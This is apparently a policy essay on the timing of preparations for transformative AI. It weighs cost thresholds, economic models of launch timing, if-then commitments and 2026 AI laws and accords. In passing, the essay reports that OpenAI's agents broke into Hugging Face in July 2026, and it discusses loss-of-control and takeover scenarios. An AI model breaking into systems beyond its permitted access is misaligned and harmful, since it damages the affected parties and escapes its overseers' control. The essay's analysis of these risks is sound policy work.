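The costly programme may still be worth doing. Its threshold is 20%, so it would pay off on average if the danger had a 50% chance of ever happening. But waiting a year is better than starting now, because it gives a 10% chance of saving the whole $20 billion, worth $2 billion, and saves $0.8 billion in interest, while the extra year of protection is worth only $2 billion. The planner has to repeat the calculation every year. If nobody has found the programme useless after a year, there is less reason to doubt it, and *f* rises from 2% to about 2.2% (0.02 / 0.9). After four such years *f* would be about 3%, and the programme should begin.

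Lead time matters because delaying preparation by a year leaves people unprotected in the year it would have been ready, which may be long after work starts. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 3% chance each year after that. If the cheap plan takes a few weeks, waiting a year costs $0.1 billion and saves $0.14 billion, so the planner should wait. If it takes five years, waiting leaves the sixth year unprotected, which costs $3 billion, so work should start immediately. But if the technology is almost certain to arrive within two years, a five-year preparation will protect hardly anyone, and the planner needs a faster plan.

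The formula also makes some disagreements about timelines look smaller. Alexander's forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2034, or about 3.6% a year. The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a 20% chance by 2039, or about 1.5% a year. Their medians are around two decades apart, but a planner could start the cheap plan now on either forecast, because *f* only has to exceed 0.14%. The costly programme needs 2.8%, so the planner should start it on Alexander's forecast and wait on the experts'. (This is only a rough comparison, since they define AGI differently.)

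### Costs and benefits that the formula misses

Some preparations delay the technology, so people go without its benefits for longer. If the $1 billion plan also caused a delay that lost people $30 billion in benefits, its threshold would rise from 1% to 31%. Arguments that justify an emergency plan may therefore not justify a pause in AI development.

Governments may also give too much weight to the costs of acting. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) points out that people can usually see what prevention costs, who pays and when, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and more widely spread, and often come later.

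A false alarm can make people ignore the next warning. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if governments pause AI too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Even if nobody listens to them, people who call for a pause can lose credibility if the disaster they warned about doesn't happen. Suppose a false alarm would make people 20% less likely to act on a later warning, and that warning has a 10% chance of being right about another preventable loss of $100 billion. The lost credibility would cost $2 billion on average, twice as much as the plan itself, and would raise the plan's threshold from 1% to about 3%.

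Preparing can produce information. The timing formula treats *q* as if planners learned just by waiting, but often someone has to run a test. A $1 billion research project with a 10% chance of showing that the $20 billion programme is useless saves $2 billion on average. That is more than the project costs, so it is worth doing even if it doesn't reduce the danger.

Bostrom's model includes tests like this. In one of his scenarios, testing moves the best time to launch a superintelligent AI about 14 months later on average and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing moves the best launch time about two years earlier and raises the average risk slightly, but people still gain overall because they wait less time for systems that pass. Tests are useful only if the people in charge will change their plans based on the results.

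### Keeping choices open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision, using the example of building on unspoiled land. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

Suppose a dam would produce electricity worth $10 million but permanently flood a valley. There is a 30% chance that the valley contains a medicinal plant worth $30 million, and a survey will settle this within a year. If the builders start now, they gain 10 − 0.3 × 30 = $1 million on average. If they wait for the survey, they lose $1 million of electricity but can leave the valley alone if the plant is there. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 = $6.3 million on average, so they should wait even if they don't mind taking risks. Henry showed that planners who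 replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

People can cite irreversibility as a reason to slow AI down, because nobody may be able to recall a dangerous system after its release. Their opponents can cite it too, because a government may find it hard to abolish an agency it has created, and nobody can bring back a patient who died waiting for a cure that AI might have found. Climate policy also risks irreversible mistakes on both sides. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a country that builds the wrong kind of power station can't get its money back. So besides knowing that a choice is irreversible, we need to know which mistake would do more harm and whether we are likely to learn anything useful before we have to choose.

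David Collingridge described a related dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the timing model, this means *r* falls while the planner waits. If the harm has a 20% chance of happening and would cost $200 billion, a fall in *r* from 50% to 45% raises the expected loss by $2 billion, even if the technology doesn't arrive that year.

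Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people could correct later. Winter and Bullock take a similar view of AI in *Radical Optionality*. They warn that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, and may miss their chance if they act too late. They recommend that governments start now to build the capacity to respond. This seems sensible, though powers created to keep options open can be hard to remove.

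Governments can also wait and make companies pay for any harm they cause. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations such liability works better than restrictions set in advance. It lets governments avoid writing rules before anyone understands the technology. But it works badly when the damage would be far more than the company could pay, and it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

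### What has delay cost in climate policy?

In 2014 the White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed studies of how much more it would cost to meet a climate target if governments started later. On average, each decade of delay raised the cost by about 40%. Factories and power stations last for decades, so a country that delays builds more high-emission ones and then has to cut emissions faster. The council also estimated that letting the world warm by 3°C instead of 2°C would cost about 0.9% of global output every year.

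The studies behind the 40% figure fix a target and compare delay with a much cheaper way of reaching it, so delay was almost bound to cost more. They don't show that the target was worth meeting.

Economists disagreed about how quickly to cut greenhouse gas emissions largely because they used different interest rates. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of about 1.4%, which makes $1 million of damage in a hundred years worth about $249,000 today. At 4%, closer to the market returns that William Nordhaus preferred, the same damage is worth about $20,000. Stern wanted large cuts quickly, while Nordhaus favoured a modest carbon tax that would rise over time.

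The choice of interest rate matters much less for a danger that may be ten years away. At 1.4%, a $1 million loss in ten years is worth about $870,000 today, and at 4% it is worth about $676,000. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade therefore can't justify waiting mainly by choosing a higher rate.

### Is the precautionary principle a good rule?

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full certainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures. This fits the threshold formula well, because it rules out waiting for proof when a 1% chance is enough to justify acting. But someone still has to estimate the costs and benefits to determine which measures are cost-effective.

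Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would forbid an activity until its supporters had shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rule is paralysing, because every option carries risks. If a government allows AI development, AI might cause a catastrophe. If the government forbids it, people might die of diseases that AI would have cured, or a less careful country might build the same systems. Applied consistently, the strong principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people often miss this because they consider only the danger that frightens them.

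This is a convincing objection to the strong principle as a general rule, though not to every precaution. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

A problem with the threshold formula is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If *L* were a quadrillion dollars, the $1 billion plan would be worthwhile at a probability of two in a million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to do some enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet, and however little you believe him, he can name a harm large enough that handing it over would be justified under the formula.

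One reply is that preparing might also cause the catastrophe. If a plan has a one in a million chance of preventing it and the same chance of causing it, the effects cancel out, no matter how large *L* is. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger. A planner should therefore want some evidence that the plan would help.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to enormous stakes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. This seems right, and it limits how far anyone can apply the formula. The Pascal's mugging objection is also a poor reply to most estimates of AI risk, because even the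 median superforecaster's 0.38% is well within the range of risks that people insure against.

### Three economic models of AI timing

Economists and philosophers have also tried to calculate how quickly society should adopt AI. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting decades, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually, and usually slowly at first. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the industries using it can't go back to the old one and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after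 40.

Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch to the new technology first. Switching every industry takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman find this slower adoption surprising. It happens partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because a short delay gives up only a small part of the benefits when the long-run benefits are huge. If the damage would be smaller than the industry's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more quickly.

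Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn as much from a year without a disaster whether or not anyone uses the technology, which makes waiting unusually attractive. If hardly any companies used it, 20 years without a disaster would be much weaker evidence of what would happen if they all did. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn to use the technology safely by using it early, which could justify trying it in a few industries.

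Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his example, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. For them, a 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use AI. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so they should stop using it immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

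As people get richer, they value their lives more highly, and at the 1% risk they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). With consumption *c* set to 1 today, the value of a year of life is

- 6 + ln *c*, if γ = 1
- 7*c* − 1, if γ = 2

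In the first case, the value reaches ten when consumption is about 55 times today's, after 40 years of rapid growth and with a one in three chance of extinction. In the second, it reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%, after four and a half years and with a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they first switch on AI. With γ = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if AI only makes them richer. If it also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%, because people tire of extra consumption much more easily than of extra years of life.

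Jones acknowledges that this model doesn't allow people to wait until AI becomes safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include a pause. Houlden later found an error in his code that had caused it to miss the best solutions. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

Bostrom does include waiting, but he counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. If the only choices were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of AI killing everyone was above 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

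If safety research can reduce the risk, it may be better to wait. But about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only while the research saves more expected life than is lost through those deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (k + 1/40)

where *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and just over nine years if it starts at 50%. If the risk falls by half each year, it is better to wait until it is about 3%.

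Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once people have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy works only if someone is able to pause at that point. He notes that the leading companies are only months apart, so one of them would have little time to pause alone.

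| Model | Main cost of waiting | What people gain by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Slower growth | Confidence that no disaster is coming | Adopt over about 40 to 60 years |
| Jones | Not included | Not included | With γ = 2, accept a 4.9% risk for faster growth, or 29% if AI also doubles lifespans |
| Bostrom | Deaths that AI could have prevented | Safer AI | Often launch at once or within a few years, but wait longer if the risk is high and falls slowly |

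The models differ mainly in what people lose by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model they lose some economic growth, while in Bostrom's many lose the chance to live for centuries. When Bostrom's choice is between superintelligence now and never, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. His results are therefore of little use to anyone who doubts that AI will cure ageing.

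Jones also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. He finds that including them can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what AI does for health. In one example with γ = 2, where AI immediately makes everyone as rich as possible, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This second result depends on a discount rate chosen so that the total value of a future with AI becomes enormous, so it would be unwise to base a policy on it.

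These models differ on how fast to develop or use AI, but that difference matters much less for preparations that don't delay it. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's reasons for hurrying should want faster safety research, because it would let people launch AI sooner and at lower risk.

### Will there be a clear signal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no moment when it is obvious that transformative AI is close. Many people would prefer to wait for such a moment before preparing. He described a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard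 it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expects nothing similar for AGI. Experts may keep disagreeing until it arrives, and even the people building a technology can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said he told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

The events of 2026 partly support him. Forecasters had plenty of evidence, including METR's November estimate, but disagreed about what it meant. A signal might still work if a government chose a measurement in advance and committed to acting when AI reached a certain level on it, without waiting for everyone to agree.

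Even a clear signal is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. People who breathed asbestos dust often developed cancer decades later, so by the time doctors could see the full harm, many more people had already been exposed. A signal six months before AGI would leave time to finish a plan that takes a month, but not one that takes five years.

A planner who is thinking of waiting can estimate the chance, *s*, that a clear signal will come in time. Suppose the danger has a 50% chance of happening and preparation would prevent a loss of $100 billion. If we ignore interest and assume there are no false signals, the average gains are

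- start now: 0.5 × 100 − *C*
- wait for the signal: *s* × 0.5 × (100 − *C*)

Waiting is better for the $1 billion plan only if the signal is at least 99% likely to come in time. For the $20 billion programme, 75% is enough. So waiting can be a mistake even if Yudkowsky isn't completely right. A small chance of missing the signal is enough to justify preparing early when preparation is cheap, but expensive preparation may be worth postponing even if the signal could fail.

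False signals make waiting less attractive, because the planner may pay for the programme when it isn't needed. They are also hard to recognise if nobody has decided beforehand what counts as a signal, as the disagreement over the Hugging Face break-in showed.

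## Which preparations should start now, and which can wait?

Governments can start most of the cheap, slow preparations now, because they would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in three years or thirty. Expensive restrictions are harder to justify if the technology may be decades away. But much of the groundwork for them is also cheap and slow, so a government can prepare to license or halt AI development long before it decides whether to do so.

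### Four tests

A planner can sort measures by how long they take to get ready, what would be lost if the forecast is wrong, how easily people could undo them, and whether they help on both short and long timelines. The table applies these criteria to six measures. Its entries are rough judgments because nobody has measured most of these factors.

| Measure | Time to get ready | Cost if the technology comes late | Can people undo it? | Useful on which timelines? | When to start |
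|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Months to two years | Small | Yes | Both | Now |
| Evaluation capacity (people and tools for testing AI) | Several years | Small | Yes | Both | Now |
| Safety research | Years | Moderate, since some of it will be on the wrong problem | Yes, but the money is gone | Both | Now |
| Legal powers for emergencies | A year or more | Small, unless officials abuse them | Often not easily | Both | Write them now, with limits and an expiry date |
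| Licensing of AI developers | Years | Large | Hard once companies and officials depend on it | Mostly short | Design it now, require it on stronger evidence |
| A halt to development | Years for an international agreement | Very large | Yes, but nobody gets the lost time back | Mostly short | Prepare the means now; halt only if the danger seems likely and near |

Even simple measures take longer than one might expect. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the legislature passed it in June 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, about 19 months later.

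Testing takes even longer, because a government needs competent testers who don't depend on the companies they check. In September 2026, California passed laws on who may audit AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors won't have to register until January 2029, though the governor soon ordered officials to meet some deadlines about a year early.

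Laws are easier to undo than people often fear. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, mostly to prevent discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes how the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before the original took effect. Companies that had prepared for the first law still lost some of that work.

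A law that is easy to repeal may be gone when people need it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

A law can also become useless without anyone repealing it. The RAISE Act covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If better methods keep cutting the operations needed to a third each year, as Epoch estimated, developers will be able to match a 10²⁶-operation system after three years with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. This is a good reason to let officials update the threshold.

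Most of the lead time for a halt to advanced AI training would go into making it possible, but most of the drawbacks would come only from the halt itself. A government would need to know who has enough computing power to train advanced AI, have the legal authority to stop them, and be able to check that other countries had stopped too. Opponents of a halt may reasonably object that having these means makes one more likely. Emergency powers carry the same risk, so the conditions for using either should be narrow.

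### Which problems can we leave to later AI?

Some work will be much easier once AI improves. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs, for example, a scientist who searches by hand will gain little by starting now. This can seem to justify preparing for superintelligence by working only on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. On this view, if alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else matters, while if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems.

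MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that lets people choose their own and others' preferences, because they expect both to come late in that period. But they think the plan would not work for several other problems.

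Sometimes a danger arrives before the AI that could help people deal with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control the more capable AI that could have helped everyone else remove the group from power.

In other cases the chance to act disappears. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may influence how many they build later. Early rules can last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

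Some solutions also take years, no matter how clever the adviser is. Politicians serve fixed terms, countries negotiate treaties slowly, and officials need time to learn enough about AI to make good decisions. This is probably the strongest part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case, because we can already observe these delays.

They also argue that people may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will have it. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to agree. But it would also have little reason to keep an earlier deal, so an early agreement is useful only if something can make the winner keep it.

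A planner can estimate whether leaving a problem to later AI is worth the risk. Suppose a problem will cost $100 billion if it is never solved. People can solve it now for $10 billion, or later, with AI's help, for $1 billion. Solving it now saves $90 billion. Waiting saves $99 billion if the help comes in time and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if the chance of timely help is above about 91% (90/99).

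But if work done now had only a 30% chance of success, it would gain $20 billion on average (0.3 × 100 − 10). Waiting would then be better if the help had more than about a 20% chance of coming in time. So the decision to start now depends on how likely today's work is to succeed as well as how urgent the problem is.

The main objection to relying on later AI is that its help may come too late, even for problems that look safe to postpone. Capable AI might arrive only a few months before the danger, and officials might not be allowed to use it or might ignore its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for this by collecting useful data, building secure systems for governments and removing purchasing rules that would slow governments down. These steps are sensible, but officials also need a way to check whether they can trust the AI before they rely on its advice, so at least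 that part of safety research can't wait.

Which preparations can wait also depends on what AI changes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several possible orders of change. If AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough leads to superintelligence, today's governments will have to deal with that superintelligence. Automating safety research and preparing a coordinated slowdown would then be especially important, and many other preparations could wait. If AI transforms the economy first, people may need laws for human-level AI agents and ways to keep governments effective during mass unemployment. If AI first improves how people forecast and make decisions, large-scale cooperation that now looks unrealistic may become possible.

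Forethought argues that understanding this order would be at least as useful as knowing the dates. That may be true, but people would have to forecast the order, and they have so far found AI's effects on the world harder to predict than its test scores.

### How the best work changes as the danger gets closer

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should do different kinds of work depending on how far away a danger is. He compared our view of the future to nearsightedness, because people can't see the details of a distant danger. They may spend years on the wrong problem or on one that others would have solved anyway, so specific research is usually more valuable later.

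Other work is more valuable early. Discovering that a movement has the wrong priorities does more good the sooner the movement changes course. Training, money and new recruits are also useful whatever form the danger takes. Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 was plausibly worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or on choosing priorities could be worth ten times as much.

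The advantage of growth depends heavily on how much time is left. A group of researchers that grows by 20% a year will be about nine times as large after 12 years but only 1.7 times as large after three. Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away, because the median expert in a then-recent survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should do much more direct work than he recommended.

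Ord also gave reasons to do some specific research early. It can reveal whether a danger is real and persuade other researchers to take the subject seriously. Some research also has stages that each depend on the one before, so hiring more people at the last minute may not make it much faster.

In a recent essay for Forethought arguing for broad timelines, Ord recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of transformative AI. He wants governments to put extra effort into the possibility that it arrives early, because that is when they will be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving that soon. New research fields and doctorates also take years but can be very valuable if there is time.

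Ord's mixture seems right for a society but harder for one person to follow. A government can pay for both a quick security test and a new university department, while a student usually has to choose between a job now and several more years of study.

### Building capacity without regulating much

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI before they decide how much regulation it needs. They would protect employees who report dangers, set up secure ways for allies to share information, and build the capacity to test AI before release. They would also publish voluntary standards for protecting a system's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to steal the system. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but impose negligible burdens on companies.

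This policy passes the four tests better than any other, though this assumes that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will probably kill everyone would see little use in a government that is well informed but still lets companies build it. Winter and Bullock also claim that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth its cost, but that isn't true of an expensive measure that hardly reduces the danger.

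### Commitments triggered by measurements

Another policy is to agree now on what to do if AI gains a certain capability. Karnofsky calls such agreements if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if its AI could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it would not release the system without strong protection against misuse. People who disagree about when AI will be able to do this can still agree on the promise, and nobody has to pay for the protection if AI never gains the capability.

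The trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. If an ability doubles every *D* months and the response takes *T* months, then

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(T/D)

Suppose AI would be dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 160 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If the safeguards take a year to prepare, work on them should start when AI can do 20-hour tasks, because the length will double three times during that year. If the length doubles every two months, work should start at 2.5 hours. Using such a threshold also requires a precise enough measurement. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent with anything from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it had passed a 20-hour threshold.

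Companies may also break their promises when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to develop more dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning makes some sense, since a less careful company may overtake one that stops alone. But that risk was foreseeable in 2023, and the reversal suggests that voluntary triggers are least reliable when the race is close. A law that applied to every company would deal with this problem within one country, though not between countries.

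### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm without having to predict exactly what AI will do. They would put many of the defences at the points that attacks target. Email filters and web browsers can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI company, by contrast, often can't tell whether a customer will use a harmless-looking email for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

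According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for the government to work with companies to protect public and private computer systems against outside threats. Better security is worth having even if AI progress stops, because human criminals attack the same systems.

Resilience is much less convincing as protection against a superintelligent AI that nobody can control, because it works only if people survive the first failures and can repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider loss of control on this scale speculative, so their policy of resilience fits their view of the risk. A planner who gives such a loss of control even a 1% chance will probably want other measures as well.

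### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Some researchers want stronger evidence before governments impose costly rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, urges governments to base AI policy on a scientific understanding of the risks. It emphasises marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If AI gives would-be attackers instructions they could easily find in a library, restricting it will not make anyone much safer.

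Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect real dangers. Some harms are hard to study before they happen, and AI companies control much of the information that researchers need. Tobacco and oil companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper therefore recommends that the first rules help people find evidence, and lists 15 goals for such rules.

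Both sides want companies to disclose more and researchers to study the risks. Bommasani and his co-authors later argued that policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. Neither side's argument supports waiting without collecting evidence.

They disagree more about what to do while the evidence is weak. Casper and his co-authors are right that a lack of evidence means little if nobody has been able to look, as when the British government reassured people about mad cow disease. But their argument works best for inexpensive rules that produce information. It is much weaker support for licensing or a halt, because companies' past concealment of dangers doesn't show that this danger is large enough to justify such measures.

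### Slowing down now

Some people argue for slowing AI development now because the other policies need time that we may not have. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a testing centre that needs five years will be too late. Slowing development would give every other measure more time, including those already under way.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

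The case for slowing down is strong if the danger is near and people use the extra time well, but weak if transformative AI is decades away, because a false alarm would then do so much harm. Someone who is unsure whether to slow down can still support outside evaluators and work on an agreement, since both would help them decide whether to go further.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

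The events of 2026 are a partial test of the common view that governments act only after something goes wrong. The table shows which measures came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the status of each measure in early December.

| Measure | When | Before or after the break-in? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | 2023 | Before | Dropped in February |
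| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final version March 2026 | Before | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Before, by a few days | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's auditor laws | Signed 9 September 2026 | After | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Amodei's call to pace development | September 2026 | After | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators |
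| White House accord | September 2026 | After | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |

New York and Illinois acted before the break-in. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 with broad support by 9 June (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks and have independent auditors check their safety practices every year. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One of its sponsors said it was meant to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*).

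These laws are fairly modest. New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, says the changes to the act followed pressure from the technology industry. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The full duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue.

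Still, New York had a law ready for January 2027 because it started early. If its legislature had passed the same bill just after the break-in, and the law had then taken 19 months to come into force, it would have done so in about February 2028.

The federal government relied on voluntary measures before and after July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June executive order. Under a framework that followed from the order, companies can let the government test advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on Goryachev's personal blog (2026). Thirty days may be enough to find a problem but not to fix it, so the tests will be much more useful if companies are willing to delay a release.

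At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But in November, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* still described it as voluntary and said there was no comprehensive federal law.

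Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, although her company sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules. An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that chose and pays it. California's new laws address this by barring auditors from checking their own earlier work or auditing companies in which they have a financial interest.

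In these cases, the binding state laws on AI developers came before the break-in and the voluntary national accord came after it. That counts against the idea that nobody prepares until there is harm, though the order may reflect differences between states and the federal government more than timing. The break-in didn't kill anyone, so we can't tell from it how governments would respond to a deadly incident.

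The accord's first deadlines are close. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. None of these milestones limits how fast the companies develop AI.
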